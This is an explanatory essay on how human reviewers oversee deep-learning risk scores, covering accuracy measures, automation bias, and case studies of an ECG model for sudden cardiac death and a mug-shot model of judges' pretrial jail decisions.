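# Human Oversight of Deep-Learning Risk Scores: When Reviewers Can Find What the Model Reveals

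## What a deep-learning risk score tells a reviewer, and what it leaves out

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a case to express how likely a given bad outcome is. The case may be a patient who could die suddenly, a defendant who could miss a court date, a child whom a caller has reported to the authorities, or a borrower who could default. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and banks have used such scores for decades, and most older ones are sums over a short list of known factors. A deep-learning risk score is one that a many-layered neural network computes from raw data, such as an image or a heart tracing, without a list of named factors.

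In many of these settings, a human reviewer sees the score before anyone acts on it and can accept it, reject it or look further. Supporters of deep-learning scores say a well-designed one can lead the reviewer to patterns and problems that nobody had examined. Critics answer that the reviewer often simply approves the system's output. Either could be true, depending on the system, and the first step in finding out which applies is to look at what the score contains.

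### How a score is made and used

Developers train a risk model on past cases, each with an input and a label that records whether the bad outcome happened. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* describes a heart model for which researchers matched Swedish electrocardiograms (ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to national death certificates. The network begins with arbitrary internal weights and computes a score for each training case. A procedure then compares the scores with the labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, cases that ended badly tend to get higher scores than cases that did not.

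Developers then test the model on cases not used in training. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes testing on the same population from external validation, which uses people from another place, period or setting.

Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system flags a case for attention. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should depend on the harm each kind of error does. In their example, a model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per malignant tumour) to 40% (three for every two). A flag therefore reflects someone's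 judgement about which errors are tolerable, and the reviewer may never learn who made that judgement.

The flag has no effect until an organisation attaches a consequence to it, such as a further test, a home visit, a stopped payment or a night in jail.

### Scorecards and neural networks

The Public Safety Assessment, a scorecard for American courts, shows how much a reviewer can read off a simple score. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, explains that the assessment uses nine factors to estimate whether an arrested person will miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for violence while awaiting trial. The score for missing court uses four of them: a charge pending at the time of the arrest, any earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and an older missed hearing. Each factor adds a fixed number of points, and the total converts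 to a scale from 1 to 6. Each local court system then uses its own table to match the scores to release conditions.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) has a one-page grid showing which of the nine factors count toward each of the three outcomes. A judge can see from the grid that age at arrest counts toward the new-arrest score but not the missed-court score. Suppose the judge also learns that the defendant missed last year's hearing because of an emergency operation. The scorecard counted the missed hearing but did not account for the reason, so the judge knows which points to discount. The operation is independent information, meaning evidence about the case that the reviewer has and the score does not already contain.

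A neural network gives the judge no such list, because it builds its own unnamed features from the raw data, layer by layer. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* that a modern network can have tens of millions of parameters, tied to inputs as meaningless on their own as single pixels. A reader learns nothing from being told that the model gives weight to one pixel. This makes independent information hard to recognise. If a doctor knows that a patient has an old scar on one lung, she cannot tell whether a network's score for the chest X-ray already reflects it, so raising the score might correct an omission or count the scar twice.

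Ludwig and Mullainathan note that even in a simple model, weight can shift between two closely related factors from one data sample to the next while the predictions hardly change, so a factor's points are a poor guide to causes. Deep networks usually predict better than simpler models, according to the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), but simpler models come close when there are only a few factors. The case for a network is strongest when the input is an image, a tracing or a text.

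Developers often try to explain a network's score with a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input where a small change would move the score most. The map does not show what about those parts matters, or which way they would have to change to raise or lower the score.

To test the method on something everyone can recognise, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to estimate age from a photograph of a face. The saliency map highlighted almost the whole face, because age shows almost everywhere. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example in which the maps for two different answers, "Siberian husky" and "flute", are essentially the same. The paper concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. Other researchers keep the network and use morphing, in which a generative model changes a real input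 step by step to raise its score.

### What a flag means for 10,000 people

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 people will have the bad outcome. The model flags 200 of the 10,000, and 14 of those flagged will have it.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 14 | 186 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 86 | 9,714 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the bad outcome occurs. Here it is 14 out of 200, or 7%, so 93% of the flags are false alarms. The model also misses 86 of the 100 true cases. Still, flagged people have seven times the group's average risk of 1%.

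The usefulness of such a model depends on what happens to the people it flags. It produces about thirteen false alarms for each true case, which may be well worth it if the next step is a cheap blood test and unacceptable if it is detention. Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because the model classifies 97.3% of people correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. A reviewer also learns little from the absence of a flag, since people without one still have a risk of nearly 0.9%, barely below the average.

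Developers more often report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the 100 true cases and 9,900 other cases form 990,000 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.8 would mean that the true case scores higher in 792,000 of them. The AUC describes the ranking of all 10,000 people and ignores the threshold, so the reviewer cannot work out from it how many flags are right. Van Calster and colleagues write that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

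The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Among people with a score of 7%, about 7 in 100 should have the outcome. If the 200 flagged people had scores averaging 40%, a reviewer would expect 80 bad outcomes and see 14. Van Calster and colleagues show that a model can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated. Their tumour model had an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

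### Case review and pattern review

Reviewers do two jobs. In case review, they judge one scored case before anyone makes a decision on it. In pattern review, they study many scores to find out what the model responds to.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of a model's behaviour over many. In their example, software flags possible bleeding in head scans. A radiologist checks the highlighted region in one patient's scan before treatment, while a safety officer monitors whether the software's performance drifts over time. Some problems, such as unequal treatment of two groups, appear only at the safety officer's level because they are patterns across many decisions and may not be visible in any one of them.

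The invented example suggests why a case reviewer will rarely discover what a model has learned. A reviewer who handles 50 of the 200 flags will see three or four true cases, far too few to show a pattern. The reviewer also learns little from a false alarm, since most flags are false alarms even when the model works as intended. If the office sends only flagged cases, the reviewer never sees the 86 people the model missed.

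Pattern review needs different tools and often different people. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes one procedure, in which researchers train a model on medical images and confirm that it can do the task. They then use the model to guide the training of an image generator, identify the visual attributes that affect the model most, and produce versions of real images with each attribute stronger or weaker. A panel of experts from several disciplines proposes explanations for the results, including social ones, as hypotheses for later research. Nobody in the procedure decides what should happen to a patient.

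### A fact, a fault or a habit

Pattern review can reveal a fact about the world, a fault in the model, or a habit of past human decision-makers. The heart model may have revealed a fact about the world. According to Scientific American, it led researchers to a slight irregularity in the tracing that the medical literature had never described.

Faults are often shortcuts, features that predict the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to what the score is meant to measure. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's example, a model trained on photographs in which every dog is outdoors and every cat indoors may learn to recognise the background. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) raises the same problem for an experiment in which a network seemed to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The criminals' pictures were all printed photographs digitised with the same process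 and camera, so the network may have learned to detect printed photographs.

A model trained on records of people's decisions can show reviewers the habits behind those decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict from a defendant's photograph whether a judge would order jail, and they state that it models the judge's decision rather than the defendant's future behavior. A court that mistook such a score for a forecast of crime would be treating its own past decisions as evidence of what the defendant will do.

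Sorting these out therefore starts with the labels. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* separates tasks whose correct answers come from events outside human judgement from tasks whose answers come from people's decisions. The two kinds can overlap. The Public Safety Assessment predicts new arrests, which depend on police decisions as well as defendants' conduct, so a score trained on arrests can reflect both.

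Testing a network on new data helps detect shortcuts. A network that has learned to recognise a camera should fail once all the pictures come from the same camera, while one that has learned a fact about the heart should still work in another country. However, a network that has learned a habit shared by judges everywhere would also work on data from elsewhere, so success on new data does not rule out a shortcut. According to the survey, people find it hard to tell whether a surprising pattern is valid or spurious, and supporters of these scores most hope to find surprising patterns.

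### Real and nominal oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful and effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful when active human involvement improves the quality of decisions, rather than being a formality or a symbolic gesture. It is effective when that involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Here, real oversight means review that can change decisions and makes them better than the score alone would. Nominal oversight exists on paper but does not improve decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, synergy, in which person and model together do better than either would alone.

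Suppose one reviewer uses a second test to check the 200 flags, keeping 12 of the 14 true cases and clearing 150 of the 186 false alarms. A quarter of the remaining 48 flags are correct. This is an improvement unless missing one case is worse than 75 false alarms. Another reviewer has no further information and rejects every second flag. About 7 true cases and 93 false alarms remain, so the positive predictive value is still 7% and half of the true cases are missed.

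Both reviewers made many overrides (decisions that go against the score), 152 in one office and 100 in the other, but only the reviewer with the second test improved the decisions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that institutions track how often reviewers override a system, and it also calls for measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions. An institution would learn little from the override rate without that second measurement.

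Formal authority to override a score is not enough either. The EDPS describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories from data such as age, education and work history. Advisers had the power to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Even a reviewer with time and authority may defer to the score. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not consult readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. More time might correct the weak form, but it is less obvious that it would correct the strong one. The definition also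 covers cases where the machine raises no flag. In the invented example, 86 of the 100 true cases carry no flag, and a reviewer who takes that as an all-clear will miss all 86.

Much of the evidence on how reviewers behave comes from studies of models simpler than deep networks. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2021 survey of these experiments, found that more of them used models such as logistic regression and decision trees than deep networks. In many others, researchers wrote the machine's answers by hand, and domain experts seldom took part. Findings about deference probably apply to deep-learning scores too, since people can defer to any number, but findings about reviewers who correct a score by checking its factors may not, because a deep network gives them no factors to check. Each case below is therefore labeled with the kind of score involved.

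## Sudden cardiac death: a heart-tracing pattern found through a risk score

The heart model from the previous section is a deep-learning risk score, and perhaps the clearest example of a discovery that supporters of such scores can cite. Obermeyer, Schubert, Ross, Mullainathan and Lingman described it in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, published in Nature in June 2026. Nature also released the referees' reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*, so outsiders can follow how the team checked its finding. Nearly all the human work in the study was pattern review. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether the score helps a doctor who is deciding about one patient.

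### Who needs a defibrillator

In sudden cardiac death, the heart typically falls into a disordered rhythm, called an arrhythmia, and stops pumping blood. Obermeyer (2025) told Congress in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* that more than 300,000 Americans die this way each year. An implanted defibrillator can detect the arrhythmia and end it with a shock. But the operation is invasive and costs up to $50,000, so doctors have to choose who gets a defibrillator.

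They choose mainly by left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measurement of the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A normal LVEF is about 55 to 70%, and Obermeyer's team counted 35% or less as reduced. The American College of Cardiology's *Optimizing the Primary Prevention of Sudden Cardiac Death* (2025) traces the reliance on LVEF to the early defibrillator trials, which made a low LVEF a main entry requirement for patients with heart failure. Treatment has improved since then. The yearly risk of sudden death was 10 to 15% in the control groups of the early trials and is about 3% in recent ones, so a low LVEF is now a weaker reason for implanting a defibrillator.

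The measure selects many patients who never need a defibrillator and misses many people who die suddenly. Obermeyer told the committee that two-thirds of implanted defibrillators never fire, so those patients had risky surgery for no benefit. Many people who do die suddenly had a normal ultrasound or never had one. In an early analysis of the team's Swedish data, reduced LVEF identified only 18% of the sudden deaths among people without defibrillators. *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a Code & Cure podcast episode by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, explains that one number cannot identify every case because a weak heart muscle is only one cause of fatal arrhythmias. An extra electrical pathway, for example, can cause one in a heart that pumps well.

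### The Swedish tracings and the network

The team gathered more than 440,000 electrocardiograms from one Swedish region and linked them to death certificates. The main analysis counted a tracing as a true case if the patient's certificate recorded a sudden cardiac death within the following year. Obermeyer said the data for this research took him ten years to build up, and that he worked with Swedish collaborators because access was quicker there than in the United States.

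Death certificates are an imperfect label for sudden cardiac death. In a touchCARDIO interview about a similar project, a researcher estimates that around half of all cardiac deaths are sudden, while death records label only a minority of them that way. When a certificate leaves out the word "sudden", a correct prediction is counted as a false alarm. The label also depends on someone's judgement about a death that often had no witness.

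The team used an ordinary 64-layer network called a ResNet, which Obermeyer calls "kind of a workhorse model" in Scientific American. Because sudden death is rare, with about 5 cases in every 1,000 tracings, they trained the network on several related tasks at once. According to Code & Cure, one part predicted sudden cardiac death in everyone. Another was trained only on patients who had died within a year to tell sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths, which should discourage the network from simply detecting that a patient is old or frail. A third part predicted whether the ultrasound would show a reduced LVEF.

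### Forty per cent of the data in a lockbox

A team that works on one dataset for years can mislead itself by overfitting. It tries many versions of a model, keeps whichever does best on the test cases, and ends up with one that fits chance quirks in those cases. The risk is greater when the team is also looking for a pattern to name, because it can keep looking until something turns up.

To guard against this, Obermeyer's team split the patients at random. It trained the network on 30% of them, tested it on another 30%, and left the remaining 40% in a "lockbox" that nobody on the team opened. All the tracings from one patient stayed together, so the network could not do well by recognising people from its training data. In the cover letter in the *Peer Review File*, the team told Nature that if the paper moved ahead, it would retrain the model in exactly the same way on the 60% it had already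 used, freeze it, and rerun the main results on the lockbox. The team conceded that the results might differ and that the editors might then change their minds.

The referees therefore reviewed an earlier model, trained on half as much data and tested on different patients. Its figures differ from the published ones and are labeled "review version" below.

The AUC for sudden cardiac death was 0.837 in the review version. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.872 on the lockbox's 119,541 tracings from 35,885 patients under 80. Serious overfitting should have lowered the AUC, but it rose, probably because the final model had twice the training data.

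Testing on a lockbox does not reveal every error, though. A local habit in filling in death certificates would have affected the locked 40% too, so the team also needed data from elsewhere.

### What the score predicted

On the lockbox, the model flagged 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and 7.0% of that group had sudden cardiac death within a year. Reduced LVEF, the ultrasound measure, flagged 1.9% of the sample, and 4.6% of that group had sudden cardiac death within a year. Out of 10,000 tracings, the model would flag 220 and find about 15 sudden deaths, while reduced LVEF would flag 190 and find about 9. About 93 of every 100 of the model's flags are false alarms, as in the invented example in the previous section.

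The two measures mostly picked out different people. Of the patients the model flagged, 86.1% did not have a known reduced LVEF. This is a share of flagged patients, not of deaths, and it includes both people whose ultrasound was normal and people who never had one. In the review version, more than three-quarters of all tracings came from patients with no LVEF on record. The rate of sudden death among flagged patients with a normal ultrasound is more informative. Patient Care Online gives it as 6.4% a year, which is higher than the rate among patients with reduced LVEF.

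The model still misses most of the people who die suddenly. In the review version, the group it flagged contained 20% of the sudden deaths, barely more than the 18% found using reduced LVEF. Doctors would benefit mainly from using both measures, since they identify different people.

The team also tested the model abroad, using data from almost 140,000 American patients, according to Dockrill (2026) in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*. The American records did not include the same outcome, so the model instead predicted ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, the arrhythmias that lead to sudden death. Its AUC was 0.822. Among the riskiest 2.2% of tracings, 29.1% preceded a recorded arrhythmia within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. In a hospital registry from Taiwan, the AUC for distinguishing patients who later had an arrhythmic arrest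 from other patients was 0.767.

Some flagged patients already had defibrillators, and their rate of sudden cardiac death was 54.4% lower than the team's statistical model predicted. That is encouraging, but doctors had chosen who got the devices. One referee noticed that, oddly, defibrillators in the review version were associated with more sudden deaths but fewer deaths overall. The authors replied that doctors give defibrillators to the people they expect to die suddenly, which makes the devices look as if they increase sudden deaths. As a check, they ran the same calculation on patients with reduced LVEF and got a result close to that of randomised trials. This makes the 54.4% more believable, but it cannot rule out that doctors chose differently among the flagged patients.

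### How morphing works

The team now had a score that predicted deaths, but they did not know what in the tracing the score responded to. To find out, they used morphing, a technique Mullainathan and Ludwig had earlier applied to photographs of defendants' faces.

Morphing needs a second network, the generator. The team used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, called its code, and its decoder rebuilds a heartbeat from the code. Training arranges the codes so that a small change to one tends to produce another plausible heartbeat.

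1. Take a real heartbeat from a low-risk patient and encode it.
2. Decode the code, give the resulting heartbeat to the risk model, and calculate which small change to the code would raise the score fastest.
3. Change the code slightly in that direction, without letting it drift too far from where it began.
4. Repeat the last two steps. According to Code & Cure, the heart team did so several thousand times for each morph.
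5. Decode the codes in order and compare the heartbeats, which together form a short film of a low-risk beat turning into a high-risk one.

Work on medical images supplies a general formula for the update, which may differ in detail from the one the heart team used:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + η ∇[ f(D(zₖ)) − β‖zₖ − z₀‖² ]

Here z₀ is the code of the real heartbeat and zₖ is the code after k steps. The decoder D turns zₖ into a heartbeat, D(zₖ), and the risk model f gives that heartbeat a score, f(D(zₖ)). The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the code raises the quantity in brackets fastest, and η sets the size of each step. The term ‖zₖ − z₀‖² is the squared distance from the starting code, and β sets how heavily that distance counts against the score, which keeps the morph recognisably close to the original beat.

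Suppose a code had only two numbers. Raising the first by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.02, and raising the second by 0.1 would lower it by 0.01. The gradient is then 0.2 for the first number and −0.1 for the second. With η at 0.5, the first step adds 0.1 to the first number and subtracts 0.05 from the second. The distance term has no effect on this step because the code has not moved yet.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) introduced a simpler form for chest X-rays in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*. It uses a single step and has no distance term. *ACAT* (2023) found that a single step sometimes didn't change the prediction enough, and it added a term that limits how far the code can move.

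Cohen and colleagues explain why changing the tracing directly, without the generator, fails. A network's score can jump when many pixels change by amounts too small to see, so the "high-risk" picture would look just like the original. The decoder prevents this because it produces only realistic pictures. It also limits what a morph can reveal, since a feature that the decoder cannot produce will never appear. When Cohen and colleagues made the codes too short, small features such as the ribs disappeared, and when they made them too long, the changes were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease.

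A morph can also contain medically meaningless changes. In an example from *ExECG* (2026), this kind of editing raised a tracing's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation, a common arrhythmia, from 0.0005 to 0.77. The edited tracing gained features of the condition, but also irregularities that atrial fibrillation does not explain. A morph therefore only suggests what the model may respond to, and someone has to check each suggestion on real patients.

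Morphs may also be of little use in case review. Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists 240 X-ray predictions, half of them wrong, once with ordinary saliency maps and once with morphs. The morphs slightly raised the radiologists' confidence when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their confidence should have dropped but did not.

### What people saw in the morphs

Some of the changes in the heart team's morphs were signs cardiologists already knew, which was reassuring. The high-risk beats showed left axis deviation, in which the heart's electrical activity points further to the left than usual, and poor R-wave progression, which can go with coronary disease.

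The unfamiliar change was in aVL, one of the twelve leads of a standard electrocardiogram. Each lead records the same heartbeat from a different angle, and in most of them the contraction of the main chambers appears as a tall spike. According to Code & Cure, the spike in aVL normally rises, falls below the baseline and then returns to it. In the high-risk morphs the fall was slurred, meaning that the line came down more slowly and never dipped below the baseline.

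The authors suggested that scar tissue (fibrosis) was breaking up the electrical signal as it crossed the heart muscle, and labeled this as speculation at a referee's request. Scientific American reports that cardiac MRI scans, available for some of the high-risk patients, showed subtle, diffuse fibrosis that would fit the morphs. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and nobody has confirmed it with biopsies.

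Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in a Nature commentary that even the most extensively studied data "could contain unread messages", as Dockrill reports. Lai had also peer-reviewed the paper, so he already knew the work well.

### Testing the slur on real patients

The morphs showed that a slurred beat raises the model's score, but not that people with slurred beats die more often or that the slur was more than a known sign in another form. To investigate further, the team measured the slur in real tracings by calculating how steeply the line moves from one moment to the next and how quickly that steepness changes. Both values are low in a slurred beat, and anyone with a digital tracing can calculate them without a neural network.

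One referee suspected that the slur mostly reflected left axis deviation, because the two tend to occur together. The authors replied with regressions that included the slur measures, the axis and the standard tracing intervals. In aVL, a change of one standard deviation in steepness was associated with a difference of about 0.10 percentage points in the yearly risk of sudden death, compared with about 0.08 points for the same-sized change in the axis. Both are noticeable next to an average risk of 0.52%, so steepness adds information beyond the axis. The evidence for the other measure, the change in steepness, was weaker, and its link with sudden death in aVL was not statistically significant.

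The researchers also considered other known signs. A delay between the start of the spike and its peak was no more common in the high-risk tracings. A notched spike should raise the two measures, whereas the slur lowers them. This is reasonable evidence that the slur is new, provided the researchers considered the right alternatives.

### One visible sign and twelve leads

Another referee found it "almost startling" that a change in a single lead mattered so much. The referee asked whether the result held up when the team repeated the morphing, and how well each lead predicted deaths by itself. The authors replied that aVL had stood out visually in every run. They then calculated the slur measures in each of the twelve leads and trained a new network on each one alone. The table gives some of the results, all from the review version.

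| What the prediction used | AUC | Sudden deaths within a year among the top 1.8% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Change in steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Network trained on aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Network trained on V5 only (a chest lead) | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| Network trained on all twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The visible sign was in lead aVL, but a network given only aVL did worse than one given only V5, where nobody had noticed anything. Measures of the slur also worked about as well in most other leads. "It almost doesn't matter which lead we use", the authors wrote in the *Peer Review File*, adding that they had expected otherwise. They now suspect a process spread throughout the heart muscle. This is hard to reconcile with another idea from the study, reported by Code & Cure, that the slur appears in aVL because that lead faces the part of the heart where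 conduction is going wrong.

The table also shows that the named pattern accounts for little of the model, and most of what the network uses has no name yet. An AUC of 0.58 is not far above chance. When patients are ranked by steepness in aVL, the top group has a yearly risk of 1.4%, almost three times the average but less than a quarter of the risk in the full network's top group. The paper acknowledges this limit and presents the slur measures as a source of hypotheses about the heart. The two measures are rough, and a better description of the slur might predict more.

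A cardiologist who has read about the slur might look for it in a flagged patient's tracing, fail to find it and conclude that the score is wrong. That override would have almost no basis, because the score could be high for many other reasons. Finding the slur would not independently support the score either, since the network had the same tracing. Knowing one feature that a model responds to can make a reviewer more confident about the score without making the reviewer better at judging it.

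### What the referees doubted

One referee thought that the American and Taiwanese tests were too different from the Swedish one to count for much, and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The American outcome was a recorded arrhythmia, not a death, and the Taiwanese patients had come to an emergency department. The authors kept the tests but added warnings to the text. They argued that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, so success on several imperfect ones is more convincing than success on one. Some cardiologists who had heard them present the work distrusted death certificates and were reassured by the detailed case investigations from Taiwan. This is a good argument that the model detects something real about hearts, but a hospital elsewhere cannot use it to work out how many of its own flags will be right.

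The same referee asked why the model predicted arrhythmias better in the United States than in Sweden, where it was trained. The authors replied in part that American patients differ more from one another in health, which makes them easier to rank. They also said that American hospitals are paid more when a patient has one of these arrhythmias, so the hospitals have more reason to test for them and record them. If that is right, some of the model's apparent success in the United States reflects how hospitals bill.

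The most practical result came from a referee's objection to the threshold. In the first draft, the team had flagged the top 1.8% of tracings in every country, but a new hospital would not know where its top 1.8% began. The team switched to a fixed cut-off, a predicted risk of about 4%. This still flagged 1.8% of tracings in Sweden, but it flagged 22.6% in the American data, and 10.9% of those were followed by a recorded arrhythmia within a year. A clinic there that adopted the cut-off would have to follow up more than a fifth of its tracings.

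The most important objection for patients came from a referee, who asked whether the top scores were picking up deaths that a defibrillator could not prevent. In Sweden, the rate of sudden death climbed steeply at the highest scores, but the rate of recorded arrhythmias did not climb as steeply. The authors answered that an arrhythmia is recorded only if someone catches it before it passes or kills the patient, and that the people at highest risk may die first. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation where doctors tested the riskiest tenth of patients about 10% less often. The simulation shows only that this explanation could be true, and the paper now mentions both possibilities. The model's AUC for arrests without an arrhythmia was 0.585, close to chance, which is more direct evidence that the model was not just predicting deaths a defibrillator could not prevent.

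A referee was also disappointed that the team had not released the model's weights, without which nobody else can run the trained network. The team replied that they would prefer to release them but were unsure how European privacy law would apply to a model trained on Swedish patients, and that other researchers can already test the slur measures on their own tracings. Outsiders still cannot check the rest of what the model found, which is much larger and remains unnamed.

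### Using the score without believing it

Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator. Chugh, who heads a cardiac-arrest research centre at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, uses deep learning in his own work. *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk* (Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues, 2024) describes a deep-learning model built from 1,827 tracings taken from patients in the Portland area before they had a cardiac arrest.

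Obermeyer would not recommend an implant based on the score either. He suggests that doctors use it to decide who gets further tests, and he told Scientific American that for this "you don't have to believe the AI at all". A doctor cannot check the network's reasoning, but a further test can give independent information about the patient.

An ultrasound adds some information to the score. In the review version, patients with a measured LVEF died suddenly more often than the model predicted, and flagged patients with reduced LVEF had a yearly rate of sudden death of 11.6%, about twice the rate for flagged patients in general. A normal result is harder to use, because flagged patients with a normal LVEF still had a yearly risk of 6.4% in the published results. A doctor who dismissed the flag after a normal ultrasound would miss the additional patients the score is meant to identify.

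A device that records the heart's rhythm for longer might do better. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) describes a second phase of the project, in which clinicians notify flagged patients and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. Obermeyer, who co-founded the health-data company Dandelion Health, told Congress that his group had begun testing the system with Providence, a large American health system. He acknowledged in the same testimony that only a randomised trial can show what an AI tool does for patients' health. The Nature paper makes the same point about giving defibrillators to the people its model flags. A randomised trial in Taiwan, described in a later section, has already tested heart-tracing alerts, a related use of such scores.

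## Jail decisions: what a model of judges found in defendants' faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on defendants' photographs. Like the heart model, it produces a deep-learning risk score, but it predicts a human decision, namely whether a judge will jail the defendant before trial.

American judges usually make this decision within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest, often in a hearing of a few minutes. The case then takes two to four months to resolve, and sometimes up to a year. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. Earlier studies had found that it also varies with the defendant's race, the weather and whether the judge's favourite football team has just lost. Researchers had to think of each influence before they could test it, and the two economists wanted a way to find influences that nobody had thought of.

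### What the photographs predicted

They downloaded records of 81,166 arrests made between January 2017 and January 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. About 51,000 remained after they dropped cases without a mug shot and other unusable records. They trained their models on 22,696 cases, reported results on another 9,604, and left 19,009 untouched until the journal had accepted the article. Judges jailed the defendant in 23.3% of the 9,604 cases.

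One model used the charge, criminal record, age and sex. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the defendant's photograph and reached an AUC of 0.625. Combined, the two models reached 0.780.

The claim that the face carries up to half of the predictable variation comes from comparing these figures. The photograph alone gives an AUC of 0.625, which is 0.125 above chance. Everything together gives 0.780, which is 0.280 above chance, so the photograph alone achieves 45% of the full model's gain over chance. Measured by R² (the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for), the photograph reaches 0.03 and everything together 0.11, so the face's share is 27%. Both are shares of what the model can predict, and nearly 90% of the variation in judges' decisions remains unexplained. Both also include information that the court file already records. For example, the network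 can detect a defendant's sex from the photograph, so 45% is not what the photograph adds to the file.

Even so, judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of photograph scores 20.4 percentage points more often than defendants in the bottom quarter. That difference is larger than the gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences (4.8 points) or between men and women (10.2 points).

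### Judges' behaviour and defendants' danger

The score describes judges' behaviour. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that claiming to predict defendants' behaviour from their faces would belong to "the long-discredited field of phrenology".

A judge could still have a defensible reason to react to a face if certain faces went along with higher risk, and to some extent they do. When the model's score rises by 10 percentage points, jailing rises by about 7 points and recorded rearrests among released defendants rise by about 6. That rise in rearrests is too small to explain all the extra jailing. In general, a 10-point rise in predicted rearrest risk goes with a 6-point rise in jailing. At that rate, about 7 points of extra jailing would require an 11.4-point rise in risk, almost twice the observed rise.

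Nobody can observe rearrests among defendants who stayed in jail. To close the gap, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among released defendants, which the economists consider implausible. They tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake. Police may also react to faces when they choose whom to arrest. If so, the 6 points overstate the link between face and crime, and the judges' mistake is larger. But the calculation covers only rearrest, not flight, the other risk that judges are supposed to consider.

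An earlier study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also modelled both judges' decisions and defendants' conduct. It concluded that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal, which fits this interpretation.

### How strangers put the pattern into words

To learn which facial features affected the network's predictions, the economists morphed synthetic mug shots until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. In one example, it rose from 13% to 41%. The two faces in a morphed pair differ mainly in the features that change the prediction, unlike the faces of two real defendants, which also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with jail.

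To avoid the risk of reading their own beliefs into the pairs, the economists paid strangers online to interpret them. In a trial run, they morphed faces by predicted age without telling the participants what differed. The participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Fifty-four people each saw 50 pairs of morphed faces and guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of jail. They learned the right answer after each guess and earned a small bonus for being correct. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. They then described the difference between the faces in their own words, and three independent research assistants sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40% of the participants mentioned how well-groomed the person looked, using words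 such as "scruffy" and "cleaner".

Participants could agree with one another and still be wrong about the network, so the economists had 343 other people rate more than 32,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants rated as better groomed got lower scores from the network. The ratings were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.14 between two people rating the same photograph. Averaging about eleven ratings per photograph in the test cases reduced the noise, but the remaining noise probably makes the links with grooming look weaker than they are.

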